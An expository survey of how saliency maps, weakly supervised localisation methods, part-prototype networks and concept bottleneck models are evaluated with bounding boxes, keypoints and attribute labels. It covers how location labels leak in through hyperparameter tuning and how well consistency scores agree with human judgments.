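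This shows that a classifier could succeed without using the tumour, but not that either of the two ResNet-50 models did. Akter and colleagues leave that question open. They also note that they used only one data set, one type of network, one saliency method and one random seed, and did not directly measure whether CGC made the maps more consistent. Someone could use the outlines to test the models by blanking out the tumour and, in a separate run, an equal area of healthy tissue. Comparing the results would give a rough measure of how much each model's output depends on the tumour, though the usual doubts about altered images would apply.

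## Weakly supervised localisation and the labels it used without counting them

In the pointing game, researchers use boxes only to score finished maps. Boxes can also affect the maps if researchers look at box scores while still choosing a method's settings. Researchers did this for years in weakly supervised object localisation, which aims to find objects without location labels. A program learns from image labels alone, such as "this photograph contains a duck", and then has to draw a box around the duck in a new photograph. Image labels are attractive because naming what is in a photograph takes much less work than drawing a box around it.

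Weakly supervised localisation grew out of a kind of saliency map that researchers also use to explain classifiers. Some people in the field later traced in detail how location labels had got into methods that were supposed to work without them, and much of what they found also applies to explanations.

### Class activation mapping

The map in question is the class activation map (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. It suits image classifiers whose final steps are simple. The last convolutional layer of such a network produces many coarse grids, one for each unit, and a unit's grid has high values where the unit has detected its visual pattern. The network pools each grid into a single number and computes the class score as a weighted sum of these numbers. CAM applies the same weights before the pooling:

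M(x, y) = Σₖ wₖ · fₖ(x, y)

Here fₖ(x, y) is the activity of unit k in one grid cell, and wₖ is the weight that connects unit k to the class. Adding up M over all the cells gives the class score. Suppose one unit detects beaks and has activity 4 in one cell, and another detects water and has activity 1 in each of three other cells. If their weights for "duck" are 2 and 1, the map has an 8 at the beak and a 1 at each patch of water. The score for "duck" is therefore 11, of which 8 comes from the beak.

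People use the map as an explanation because it splits the score exactly among the cells of the last layer. It is less exact about pixels. Each cell summarises a fairly large area of the photograph, so the value at the beak may depend partly on what surrounds it.

To find an object, Zhou and colleagues stretch the map to the size of the photograph, keep the pixels above 20% of the map's maximum, and draw a box around the largest connected region.

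### Finding an object and explaining a decision

The maps for "hen" and "briard", a breed of sheepdog, concentrated on the animal's head. That is a defect if the map is meant to find the object, for the same reason that a map of just the elephant's head fails the box test, but it may be right if the map is meant to explain the classifier. If the classifier recognises hens by their heads, a map of only the head is more faithful than a map of the whole hen.

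Most later work tried to widen the maps. Hide-and-Seek hides random patches of the training photographs, and CutMix pastes in patches from other photographs, so that the classifier cannot always depend on the head. ACoL and ADL erase the strongest features during training to make the network use others. SPG trains the network on rough foreground and background masks derived from its own activity. These methods change the classifier as well as the map, so a wider map may be faithful to a classifier that uses more of the animal.

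Other methods separate the map from the classification. In *TriLite*, Sabaghi and Oramas (2026) attribute CAM's narrow maps to its explanatory nature, since it highlights what is relevant to classification. Their system feeds features from a large pretrained network to two branches, one that names the object and one that locates it. Given the correct class, it finds the bird in 98.5% of the test photographs in CUB-200-2011 (CUB), which covers 200 species. The locating branch runs independently of the naming branch, so its map does not explain how the system named the bird.

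### Why image labels do not settle where the object is

Choe, Oh and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Weakly Supervised Object Localization Methods Right*, argue that weakly supervised localisation is ill-posed, meaning that image labels do not contain enough information to determine where the object is. They treat localisation as a decision about each small patch of a photograph. Each patch shows one cue, M, such as a duck's head, a duck's feet or water. Y is 1 if the photograph's label is "duck", and T is 1 if the patch is part of the duck. The program must predict T, but its training labels give only Y.

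They then assume, generously, that the program has learned the exact probability of the label "duck" given each cue, p(Y = 1 | M). It marks every patch for which this probability is at least some threshold τ. According to their lemma, a threshold that marks the object and nothing else exists if and only if

p(Y = 1 | M_fg) / p(Y = 1 | M_bg) ≥ 1

for almost every pair of a foreground cue M_fg and a background cue M_bg. In words, every part of the object must be at least as strong a sign of the class as every part of the background.

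Suppose that feet give a 0.6 probability of "duck" and water gives 0.8. A threshold of 0.6 or lower marks both the feet and the water. A threshold above 0.6 and up to 0.8 marks only the water, and a higher one marks neither. No threshold marks the feet without also marking the water.

Such probabilities could easily arise. A collection might contain 100 patches of webbed feet, 60 of them in photographs labelled "duck" and the rest in photographs of geese and gulls. It might also contain 1,000 patches of water, 800 of them in duck photographs. Choe and colleagues suggest adding photographs that show the misleading background without the object. With another 1,000 patches of water from empty lakes, water's probability falls to 800 out of 2,000, or 0.4, and a threshold of 0.5 separates it from the feet, at 0.6. This requires no hand-drawn boxes, but whoever adds the photographs has to know that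 water is the problem, which is itself knowledge about location.

The lemma covers only programs that score each patch by this probability. A program that also assumed, for example, that objects are compact might keep the feet and drop the water. But its developers would have to choose the assumption and its weight, and the obvious way to choose is to try several options and compare the results with bounding boxes.

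This map is an accurate explanation of a classifier that treats water as stronger evidence than feet. Removing the water from the map would make it better for locating ducks but less faithful to the classifier.

### How boxes entered through tuning

Every method has settings, or hyperparameters, that its developers choose, such as the size of the patch to hide or the threshold τ. Image labels give little guidance on how to choose them, so developers used bounding boxes.

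From the start, weakly supervised localisation used box labels without counting them. On the test set of the ImageNet competition, Zhou and colleagues' best network had an error of 42.9%, the share of photographs for which none of its five guesses had both the right class and a good enough box. They then changed how they used the five guesses, submitting a tight and a loose box for each of the two most likely classes and one loose box for the third. This cut the error by 5.8 points, to 37.1%. Although the network never trained on boxes, they chose this rule because it had helped on the validation photographs, and they needed those photographs' boxes to know that.

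Choe and colleagues found similar choices in later work. Hide-and-Seek picked its threshold by "observing a few qualitative results", and SPG searched over a grid of values. Hide-and-Seek, ACoL and ADL all compared settings by their scores on the test set.

The threshold alone can create an apparent improvement. Suppose CAM gives a dog's head a value of 1.0, its body 0.15 and the background 0.02. At the usual threshold of 0.2, only the head remains and the box is too small. A method that takes the square root of every value would give 1.0, 0.39 and 0.14, so the same threshold would keep the whole dog, although the ranking of the pixels has not changed. With a threshold of 0.1, the original map would have produced the same box. Choe and colleagues saw something similar in real maps. Hide-and-Seek and ACoL spread the high values over more of the object than CAM did, but their boxes were not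 much better once each method had its best threshold.

### Scores that do not depend on one threshold

Choe and colleagues therefore proposed scores that consider every threshold. Box accuracy is the fraction of images for which the predicted box overlaps the annotated one well enough:

BoxAcc(τ, δ) = (number of images with IoU ≥ δ) / (number of images)

Here τ is the threshold that turns the map into a box, and δ is the required intersection over union (IoU), usually 0.5. The maximal box accuracy is the result at the best threshold:

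MaxBoxAcc(δ) = the largest value of BoxAcc(τ, δ) over all τ

The same τ applies to every image, so the score cannot be raised by tuning τ for each one. A later version, MaxBoxAccV2, averages the results for δ = 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. It also considers a box around every connected region of the map, whereas the first version used only the largest region.

When annotators have drawn masks, pixel average precision (PxAP) is available. At each threshold, precision is the fraction of marked pixels that belong to the object, and recall is the fraction of the object's pixels that the map marks. PxAP is the area under the curve of precision against recall:

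PxAP = Σ precision(τₗ) · (recall(τₗ) − recall(τₗ₋₁))

For example, suppose an object covers 100 pixels. A high threshold marks 50 pixels, all on the object, so precision is 1 and recall is 0.5. A lower threshold marks 125 pixels, including the whole object, so precision is 0.8 and recall is 1. With only these two thresholds, PxAP is 1 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9.

Choe and colleagues treat the box score as a surrogate for the mask score, which they would use everywhere if masks were less expensive. When a heron's wings are spread, a map can get a perfect box score by reaching the bird's extremities, even if it marks little of the bird. In a test of explanations, the box is therefore a substitute for a mask that is itself only a proxy annotation.

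### Six methods under the same rules

Choe and colleagues compared CAM with five methods meant to improve on it, giving each method the same location labels and the same number of tries at choosing settings. They used three network architectures and three collections of photographs. For each collection they set aside images with location labels, separate from the test set, with 10 images per class for ImageNet, about 5 for CUB and 25 for OpenImages. For every combination of method, network and collection, they tried 30 random choices of settings, kept the one that did best on the set-aside images, and ran it on the test set. The whole search took about 9,000 GPU hours.

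The table shows the results averaged over the three networks, measured by MaxBoxAcc for ImageNet and CUB and by PxAP for OpenImages. The figures for the five later methods are differences from CAM in percentage points.

| Method | ImageNet | CUB | OpenImages | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAM | 63.5 | 68.8 | 59.1 | 63.8 |
| Hide-and-Seek | −0.1 | +1.9 | −1.3 | +0.2 |
| CutMix | +0.3 | −0.4 | +0.4 | +0.1 |
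| ADL | −1.4 | +2.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 |
| ACoL | −1.4 | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.9 |
| SPG | 0.0 | −2.8 | −0.5 | −1.1 |
| Training directly on the set-aside labels | 66.3 | 92.0 | 68.7 | 75.7 |

The best of the later methods beat CAM by 0.2 points on average. Previously published gains were much larger. Between CAM and ADL, the best reported score rose from 49.4% to 62.3% on CUB and from 43.6% to 48.7% on ImageNet. Those older scores also required the classifier to name the object correctly, so some of the gain may have come from better classification. The centre baseline averaged 52.3, only 11.5 points below CAM.

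The comparison isn't perfectly fair to the newer methods. Choe and colleagues gave every method the same training time, and they think this is why, in one case, their version of ADL did much worse than its developers had reported. They also kept whichever stage of training did best on the set-aside images, but later decided that these peaks in performance were mostly noise. In the journal version, *Evaluation for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (Choe, Oh and colleagues, 2020), they used the final stage and the revised scores. CAM averaged 64.5 in that version, and none of the later methods beat it.

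The last row of the table comes from a simple network that learned to separate foreground from background using only the set-aside labels. Its average of 75.7 is 11.9 points above CAM's. About two-thirds of that lead comes from CUB, where it scored 92.0, and on ImageNet it led by only 2.8 points. Every photograph in CUB shows a bird, so a thousand photographs labelled with boxes are enough to train a good bird detector. Using this network is almost exactly the low-effort strategy of running a bird detector and ignoring the classifier. Training on the labels that researchers had used only to choose settings therefore improved localisation more than the methods designed to widen the maps.

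The journal version also scores some ordinary saliency methods on how well they locate objects. On OpenImages, CAM reached 60.5, integrated gradients 57.5, the plain gradient 54.8 and guided backpropagation 54.2, compared with 46.7 for the centre baseline. Guided backpropagation scored only 0.6 points below the plain gradient and 7.5 above the baseline, although it had failed the random-weights check.

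### Pseudo-boxes in place of manual ones

Choe and colleagues' rules still need location labels to choose the settings and to find the best threshold on the test set. Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2024), in *A Realistic Protocol for Evaluation of Weakly Supervised Object Localization*, object that a real user would not have labels for either purpose. For ImageNet alone, somebody has to annotate 10,000 set-aside photographs.

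They first tested what happens if developers choose the model by its classification accuracy, which requires only image labels. On CUB, CAM's score fell from 70.4% to 29.4%, about half the score Choe and colleagues measured for the centre baseline. It fell because the maps fit the boxes best early in training and then get worse while the classifier is still improving.

People who use a classifier usually want the most accurate version, but the box scores in the literature often belong to an earlier, less accurate one, because boxes helped to choose the model as well as the map. Box scores may decline later in training because the classifier gradually learns to depend on a few telling parts of the bird. Its later maps could then be at least as faithful as the earlier ones and still fit the boxes worse. Murtaza and colleagues did not test faithfulness, so this remains a guess.

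To solve this, the researchers had programs draw the boxes on the set-aside images, and they tried three. Selective Search groups similar neighbouring pixels and needs no training. A region proposal network is trained on boxes from other collections to propose places where objects might be. CLIP is trained on pictures and captions from the internet, and the researchers drew a box around the largest region it highlighted for the class name. The first two produce many boxes per image, so the researchers kept those containing the peak of a CAM map and used a classifier to choose among them.

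These pseudo-boxes only roughly match manual boxes, with an average overlap on CUB of 71% for the region proposal network, 69% for CLIP and 40% for Selective Search. They were still good enough for choosing a model. When Murtaza and colleagues used them to choose both the model and the threshold, CAM scored 68.9% with the region proposal network and 68.0% with CLIP, compared with 69.2% with manual boxes. With Selective Search it scored 22.8%, mainly because the chosen thresholds were poor.

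Pseudo-boxes remove most of the manual work and the need to look at the test set's boxes, but they still depend on location information. The region proposal network learned from boxes that people had drawn on one collection, and those boxes now help to choose the settings for another. Two of the three sources also use CAM's peak to select the boxes, which could favour methods whose maps resemble CAM's. Murtaza and colleagues acknowledge that choosing a model without any location labels is still an open problem.

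They also showed that selecting a model takes little information. In a separate experiment, they used increasingly distorted versions of the manual boxes, and the selected models hardly got worse. If crude boxes are enough, a developer who looks at a few dozen maps and keeps the setting that looks best may be giving the method much the same help.

### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has adopted much of the 2020 proposal. Sabaghi and Oramas describe its image datasets as the standard for nearly all later studies, and they used validation data to choose the weighting in their training objective. *Learning from Synthetic Data via Provenance-Based Input Gradient Guidance* (2026) uses the published code and reports MaxBoxAccV2 at all three overlap levels. Older practices also continue, as in *Region-CAM* (2025), which reports the ImageNet scores that mix classification with localisation,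 though it also compares methods across thresholds.

Pseudo-boxes have not replaced selection by localisation performance, even in work by the researchers who proposed them. In *TeD-Loc*, Murtaza, Belharbi and colleagues (2025) present a system that learns from CLIP, and they choose the final model by how well it localises. They see an advantage in having one model, chosen this way, that can both name and find the object.

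Liang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization*, address the problem by using boxes openly. They train a classifier with an added gate, a small module that learns from boxes which parts of the image to let through, and they state that this is no longer learning from image labels alone. They chose their settings on validation images. On CUB, MaxBoxAccV2 for the classifier's Grad-CAM maps rose from 0.584 to 0.715, while accuracy barely changed. Training the map itself to match the boxes raised the score to 0.769 but lowered accuracy by about one point.

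Liang and colleagues used the boxes in training, so they could measure what the boxes contributed. When they gave each photograph the box from a different photograph, the score rose to 0.619, about a quarter of the full gain. Those boxes contain information only about where birds usually are and how large they look, not about the particular bird. In another version, the gate learned from the boxes but the classification bypassed it, and the score reached 0.683. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes in the network's features. As in the brain tumour study, the classifier may have changed without its maps becoming more faithful.

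The problem is harder in medical imaging. ChestX-ray14, a large public collection of chest X-rays, has 984 boxes for localisation, all of them in the test set. Qiu (2026) points out in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* that anyone who tunes a localisation method on this collection is tuning it on the test set. He includes his own method, PACE, in this criticism. PACE multiplies a class activation map (CAM) by a second map that shows how unusual each part of the X-ray looks compared with the same part of 1,000 others. A separate network produces the second map without any information from the classifier.

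With the usual settings, PACE's box had an IoU of at least 0.1 with the annotated box in 63.6% of cases, compared with 52.7% for CAM. Much of that lead depended on the settings. CAM's boxes were far too large at the standard threshold, and when Qiu adjusted the thresholds so that both methods drew boxes of similar size, the lead shrank from 10.8 points to 5.0. When he drew the box around the region containing the map's peak instead of the largest region, PACE fell to 42.0%, while CAM fell only to 52.2%. He then applied PACE unchanged to a second collection, where it scored 5.6 points below CAM and 4.2 points above Grad-CAM.

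Qiu also tested whether the maps described the classifier. He covered each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn, recorded how much the class score changed, and computed the rank correlation between these changes and the map. The correlation was 0.22 for CAM, 0.20 for Grad-CAM and 0.15 for PACE. PACE came last with all three classifiers and again on the second collection. The correlations are all low, and covering cells has the usual drawbacks of a perturbation test, but one would expect PACE to come last because half of its map comes from a network the classifier never uses. Qiu concludes that PACE is a localiser and does not explain the model.

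### Settings as supervision for explanations

Saliency methods also have many settings, such as the layer, the blur width and the size of the patches to hide. If developers choose these by comparing maps with boxes, the boxes are part of the method's supervision, even though no training algorithm uses them. For instance, in the journal version of their study, Choe and colleagues used the set-aside labels to decide how much to blur the gradient maps. That makes sense for finding objects, but someone who wants to explain a classifier would need another reason to choose the same blur.

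If the two methods in the example of the 100 bird photographs were two settings of one method, a developer who tuned it against boxes would choose the setting that always marks the bird. The score would rise by 20 points, but 20 of the explanations would become unfaithful.

Tuning on one set of photographs and testing on another guards against settings that happen to suit the test photographs, which is a real danger with 984 X-ray boxes. But if both sets have boxes around the birds, a setting that always hides the water will do well on both. Developers could avoid this bias by choosing settings without the boxes, using a test that queries the classifier, such as deletion. If they do use boxes, they should report how many, along with the score of a simple detector trained on the same ones. A saliency method that scores below that detector may still give good explanations, but its box score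 is not evidence that it does.

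## Bird keypoints as the test of prototype networks

Part-prototype networks are image classifiers that explain a decision by matching patches of the photograph to patches from training photographs. Their developers claim that each stored patch stands for one recognisable part, such as a cuckoo's head. Researchers usually test this claim with keypoints, the single pixels that annotators placed on the parts of each bird. A bounding box is little help here because it shows roughly where the bird is, but not where its beak or tail is.

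### How a part-prototype network classifies a bird

Most of these networks follow ProtoPNet, which appeared in 2019. Huang, Xue and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks*, set out its design. An ordinary image network, called the backbone, turns the photograph into a coarse grid and computes a list of numbers for each cell. A prototype is a list of the same length. The classifier compares each prototype pⱼ with every cell z of photograph x and keeps the highest similarity:

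gⱼ(x) = max over z of Sim(z, pⱼ)

The score for species k is a weighted sum of these similarities:

scoreₖ(x) = Σⱼ wₖⱼ · gⱼ(x)

The usual bird model has ten prototypes for each of 200 species. A prototype's weight is positive for its own species and negative for the others. If three cuckoo prototypes have similarities of 4, 2 and 1 to an image, and each has a weight of 1 for the cuckoo, they add 7 to the cuckoo score.

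A user can't interpret a prototype as a list of numbers, so the training program periodically replaces each prototype with the most similar cell from a training photograph of the same species. The user then sees a patch of that photograph next to the best-matching patch of the new photograph.

Part of this explanation is faithful by design. The species score is the weighted sum, so each prototype's contribution doesn't have to be estimated. But the design does not guarantee that a prototype corresponds to one part of the bird. It may match the head in one photograph and the belly in the next. The design also does not guarantee that the patch shown produced the similarity.

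### Turning keypoints into scores

CUB contains 11,788 photographs of birds, which researchers also use for weakly supervised localisation. Its 15 keypoints mark the back, beak, belly, breast, crown, forehead, nape, tail and throat, plus the left and right eyes, legs and wings.

Huang and colleagues use the keypoints to work out which part a prototype has matched. They enlarge the prototype's grid of similarities to the size of the photograph, find the highest point, and centre a window of 72 by 72 pixels on it. They then record which keypoints fall inside the window as a list oⱼ(x) of 15 ones and zeros. Averaging these lists over all the test photographs I of the prototype's species gives the frequency of each part:

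aⱼ = (1 / |I|) · Σ oⱼ(x), summed over the photographs x in I

A prototype counts as consistent if its most frequent part reaches 0.8. The consistency score is the fraction of the M prototypes that do:

S_con = (1 / M) · Σⱼ 1[ max(aⱼ) ≥ 0.8 ]

Here 1[ ] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Suppose a species has 30 test photographs. If the window contains the tail in 25 of them, the frequency is 0.83 and the prototype is consistent. If it contains the tail in only 23, the frequency is 0.77 and the prototype is not consistent, unless the window contains some other part often enough.

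For the stability score, the researchers add random noise ξ with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the photograph, draw the window again, and check whether the list of keypoints is exactly the same:

S_sta = (1 / M) · Σⱼ [ fraction of photographs in I with oⱼ(x) = oⱼ(x + ξ) ]

Only 15.1% to 31.6% of ProtoPNet's prototypes were consistent, depending on the backbone, and its stability was only 53.8% to 60.4%. TesNet, a later network that forces a species' prototypes to differ from one another, had a consistency of 46.8% to 63.1%. Huang and colleagues' own network reached 56.5% to 72.0% without using keypoints in training. It makes the backbone's deep layers keep the spatial layout of its shallow ones, and it bases each species' score only on that species' prototypes.

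ProtoPNet's low scores were useful because its developers and imitators had mostly supported their claims with a few hand-picked pictures in which the prototypes matched sensible parts.

Networks with higher consistency also tended to be more accurate. Huang and colleagues' explanation is that a network will make mistakes if it compares the head in one photograph with the stomach in another. The correlation fits that explanation, but better-trained networks might well do better on both measures for other reasons.

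A user who sees a prototype of a cuckoo's head may draw three separate conclusions: that the prototype matches the head in every photograph, that a person would recognise the match, and that the classifier relied on the head. Keypoints are fairly direct evidence about whether a prototype matches the same part of the bird across photographs. They are weaker evidence about whether people recognise the match, and no evidence about whether the classifier relied on that part.

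### What fits inside the window

The consistency score is a coarse test even of whether a prototype keeps to one part. The window is 72 by 72 pixels, centred on the peak, and covers 10.3% of a 224 by 224 image. On many birds, that is enough to take in most of the head. Seven of the 15 keypoints are on the head and neck: the beak, crown, forehead, nape, throat and both eyes.

Suppose that in 30 photographs of a species, the forehead is always within 36 pixels of the beak, crown and throat, both horizontally and vertically. A prototype peaks on the beak in ten photographs, on the crown in ten, and on the throat in ten. The forehead is inside the window every time, so its frequency is 1.0 and the prototype counts as consistent. Yet the prototype has matched three different parts and never peaked on the forehead. If the explanation presents it as a forehead prototype, this is a hidden failure.

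Because of the window, a prototype that responds to background can also be counted as matching a body part. For example, a prototype that peaks on the branch just below a perching bird may have a leg keypoint inside its window in nearly every photograph, and it would then count as a consistent leg prototype.

Other regions have no label at all. On a large bird, the tip of a spread wing can be more than 36 pixels from every keypoint, including the wing's. A prototype that matched the wing tip in every photograph would have a frequency of zero for all 15 parts and would fail the test. A prototype that always matched the water behind a duck would also fail, even if the classifier relied on the water.

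The stability score treats such regions in the opposite way. If the window contains no keypoints before or after the noise is added, the two lists are identical and the prototype counts as stable, even if it jumped from one corner of the sky to the other. But a prototype that moves by two pixels fails if the move brings one more keypoint into the window.

How much of the bird the window covers also depends on how researchers prepare the photographs. Many crop each one to the bird's bounding box before resizing it to 224 by 224 pixels, so the window covers about a tenth of the box. Without cropping, the box might be half as wide and half as high as the image. The same window would then cover 41% of the box, and a prototype whose location on the bird varies between images could much more easily keep some keypoint inside the window.

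### Objections to the scores, and a defence

In *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks*, Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2023) use both scores to evaluate their own network, PixPNet, but criticise them. They call the window size arbitrary because it is the same for every network, however large an area each grid cell depends on. They also call the 0.8 threshold arbitrary. A network would score 0% if its prototypes all had a top frequency of 0.79, but 100% if they all reached 0.80. Carmichael and colleagues prefer to average the frequencies directly. Most of the averages they computed were between 0.6 and 0.8, where a threshold of 0.8 discards the most information.

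Carmichael and colleagues changed how the score treats left and right. A prototype that matches whichever wing is visible might contain the left wing in half the photographs and the right wing in the other half. With separate labels, each wing has a frequency of 0.5 and the prototype fails. Carmichael and colleagues count the two wings as one part because people see them as the same thing and training programs routinely flip the images. They also leave out photographs in which the part is hidden, whereas Huang and colleagues' formula averages over all photographs.

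Their last objection is that the keypoints cover only parts of birds. Prototypes are known to match oceans, tree branches and human hands, which can help to identify a species. The keypoints cannot show that a prototype has matched something other than the bird, and because the window is wide, the prototype may be wrongly labelled as a bird part.

Carmichael and colleagues still defend the scores because anyone can reproduce them and use them to compare networks. This is an advantage over a handful of chosen pictures, and over human studies, which Huang and colleagues consider laborious and subjective. The results are also fairly reliable. In Huang and colleagues' tests, the networks ranked in the same order of consistency with all five backbones, from worst to best: ProtoTree, ProtoPNet, ProtoPool, Deformable ProtoPNet and TesNet.

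Comparisons between papers are less reliable. Carmichael and colleagues computed PixPNet's scores on uncropped photographs, with left and right parts merged, and compared them with scores from the earlier study, mostly for networks that use cropped photographs. The merging and the lack of cropping probably both favour PixPNet. Its consistency of up to 69.5%, against 24.9% for ProtoPNet, is therefore hard to interpret, although a difference that large may well be partly real.

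### What people see in the prototypes

Two groups of researchers have asked people directly. In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2022) ran 19 studies, each with 50 participants recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. The studies covered ProtoPNet, ProtoTree (which arranges its prototypes in a decision tree) and two methods that produce heat maps. The researchers hid the species names so participants had to use the explanations.

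In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. With ProtoPNet, they accepted 73.2% of the correct predictions but also 53.6% of the wrong ones. In a harder task, they saw explanations for four possible species and had to pick the correct species. They chose correctly 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

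Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked, and their ratings were apparently not closely related to the networks' similarity scores. For ProtoTree, the correlation was only 0.06. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant relationship.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to parts of this design, arguing that people use fine-grained rating scales inconsistently and that the rectangles ProtoPNet draws often include more than the region the prototype matched. They tested six part-prototype networks on images of birds, cars, and a selection of cats and dogs. They outlined the matched region itself and asked people to choose between two pictures, with "both" and "none" as options in the main version. Workers had to pass a qualifying test, and the study included questions with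 known answers to catch those who were careless.

One experiment tested whether the prototype itself was acceptable, and another tested whether the region it matched in a new photograph showed the same concept. The table lists these results beside Huang and colleagues' scores for the same five types of network, with a ResNet34 backbone.

| Network | Consistency (%) | Stability (%) | People accept the prototype (%) | People accept the match (%) |
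|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoTree | 10.0 | 21.6 | 89.6 | 35.0 |
| ProtoPNet | 15.1 | 53.8 | 65.5 | 40.4 |
| ProtoPool | 32.4 | 57.6 | 61.1 | 31.7 |
| Deformable ProtoPNet | 39.9 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 35.0 |
| TesNet | 53.3 | 65.4 | 95.2 | 43.0 |

TesNet is best in every column. ProtoTree has the lowest consistency, but people accepted nearly nine in ten of its prototypes. Across the five networks, the rank correlation between consistency and the acceptance of prototypes is exactly zero. The correlation between consistency and the acceptance of matches is about 0.5, with two networks nearly tied. One would expect the second correlation to be higher than the first, because consistency concerns what a prototype matches in new photographs, and a prototype can look clear while matching many different things.

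Five networks are too few to establish either correlation. The two studies also used different backbones, and Davoodi and colleagues pooled their results over three kinds of image. The keypoint test may also put ProtoTree at a disadvantage, because the formula ties each prototype to one species, while a branch of ProtoTree's decision tree can apply to many. Still, people rejected more than half the matches for every network, including TesNet, so a consistency score of 53.3% evidently doesn't mean that people will recognise 53.3% of the matches.

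These human judgements measure plausibility. Davoodi and colleagues told participants that a good patch contains identifying parts of the subject "and only such regions/parts". A participant who followed the instructions would therefore reject a prototype that showed water, even if the classifier relied on the water.

### What the classifier relied on

Each prototype's contribution to the species score is known exactly, so most of the uncertainty is about which pixels the network relies on. Carmichael and colleagues point out that in most of these networks, every grid cell depends on the whole photograph. The cell at the beak may be highly similar to a prototype partly because of the water behind the bird. The picture shows the user only the beak, and the keypoint test confirms that the similarity peaks there.

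PixPNet reduces this problem by ending the backbone at an earlier layer, where each cell depends on a smaller area of the image. In one version, the average cell depends on 9.7% of the image, slightly less than the 72 by 72 window covers. PixPNet also draws the map using the exact area that each cell depends on, whereas ProtoPNet stretches the grid over the photograph.

Carmichael and colleagues compared the two ways of drawing the map on the same trained networks. With a version of VGG16 as the backbone, consistency was 44.1% with the stretched grid and 69.5% with the new map. The classifier, its prototypes and its accuracy were identical, so the 25-point difference came entirely from how the researchers converted grid cells into pixels.

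The new map also did better on a variant of the insertion test that starts from random pixels and measures how quickly the prototype's similarity recovers. For VGG16, recovery took 32.0% of the pixels with the new map and 55.5% with the old one. The new map did better on this test for all ten backbones and had higher consistency for eight of them, which is some convergent evidence for the keypoint score. But for ResNet50, consistency fell from 53.5% to 47.9% while the insertion result improved, so a researcher who chose maps by keypoints would have kept the one that did worse on the insertion test. The usual doubts about altered images also apply to this test.

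Tan, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks*, raise a separate problem with the heat maps. ProtoPNet keeps only the highest similarity, so the rest of a prototype's map may have no effect on the species score, even where it is bright. Their method splits the final weights of an ordinary trained classifier into prototypes and averages over the whole grid, so the contributions of all the cells add up exactly to the score. Tan and colleagues then evaluate it with the same keypoint scores, which use only the window around the peak and so leave out most of the cells that went into their model's decision.

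A classifier's reliance on whole prototypes is easier to test. Davoodi and colleagues reran the bird classifiers with only the ten most active prototypes for each photograph. ProtoPool, which shares its prototypes among species, made its original decision for only 12% of the photographs. With 100 of its 202 prototypes, it did so for only 39%. An explanation that shows ten ProtoPool prototypes therefore omits much of what the decision depended on, whether or not those ten are consistent.

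The researchers also found that a classifier can be accurate with prototypes that people would not recognise. On the cat and dog images, TesNet reached about 88% accuracy with a single prototype for each of the seven classes, although the prototypes looked little like the regions they matched. The classifier only needs the right class's prototype to be closer to the image than the other six are.

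### Use of the scores from 2024 to 2026

Recent papers still use the keypoint scores, often with additions. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports both scores and adds measures of how distinct a model's prototypes are and how much of the object they cover. *Tell me why* (2025) adapts the keypoint scores to FunnyBirds, a synthetic collection with five labelled parts, and also measures how important each part is to the model's prediction. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025) uses a related measure called purity, the percentage of a prototype's patches that show its most common part, along with people's judgments of whether the prototypes seem inconsistent.

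*Keeping Parts Honest* (2026) compares its parts with the 15 keypoints using two standard measures of agreement between groupings. Splitting coarse parts into smaller ones, instead of finding 16 parts directly, raised the scores from 60.4 to 68.6 and from 35.0 to 51.0. These measures avoid the 0.8 threshold, but the comparison is still with bird anatomy.

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, report a consistency of 50.5% and a stability of 75.9%, both second-best in their comparison, for a network whose prototypes are fixed in advance and compete for each grid cell. They warn against generalising from it because CUB was the only one of their five main collections with labelled parts. The comparison also mixes backbones. The figures for ProtoPNet, ProtoTree and ProtoPool match Huang and colleagues' results with ResNet152, while OPAL used the newer ConvNeXt-Tiny. ProtoPNet's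 consistency varied by 16.5 points between backbones in the 2022 study.

A comparison within OPAL is more informative because it holds the backbone fixed. When Carretero and colleagues removed the competition between prototypes and the rule that keeps only each prototype's highest value, accuracy fell by just 0.6 points, but consistency fell from 50.5% to 40.3% and stability from 75.9% to 65.1%. They conclude that the two mechanisms produce "faithful and localized evidence". The scores support the claim that prototypes keep to the same places on the bird more often with these mechanisms, but they don't show that the evidence is faithful, because neither score tests whether changing those places changes OPAL's decision.

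## Coarse part labels and species-level attributes as tests of where a model looks

A prototype network explains its output with patches of photographs. A concept bottleneck model instead predicts named attributes, such as "red legs" or "hooked beak", and then predicts the class from them alone. A user can read the attributes to see why the model predicted a gull rather than a tern, and can correct one to see whether the output changes.

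Researchers can check such an explanation by comparing the predicted attributes with labels. For birds, most researchers use labels that describe the species rather than the individual photograph, so a model can match them almost perfectly without looking at the part of the bird that an attribute refers to.

### Concept bottleneck models and the majority vote

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, describe the design as two functions in sequence:

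species = f(g(x))

Here g turns the photograph x into a score for each attribute, and f turns those scores into a species. In the bird model, g is a deep network with 112 outputs, and f computes a weighted sum of those outputs for each species. Developers can train g and f separately or jointly. In joint training, mistakes about the species also change how g scores the attributes.

On CUB, the collection whose keypoints researchers use to test prototypes, the models got about 3% of the attributes wrong. The joint version misnamed the species in 19.9% of photographs, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary classifier. Koh and colleagues took the low attribute error as a sign that the model's attributes matched the real ones. They added in a footnote that a model using misleading correlations can also score well if the validation photographs contain the same correlations.

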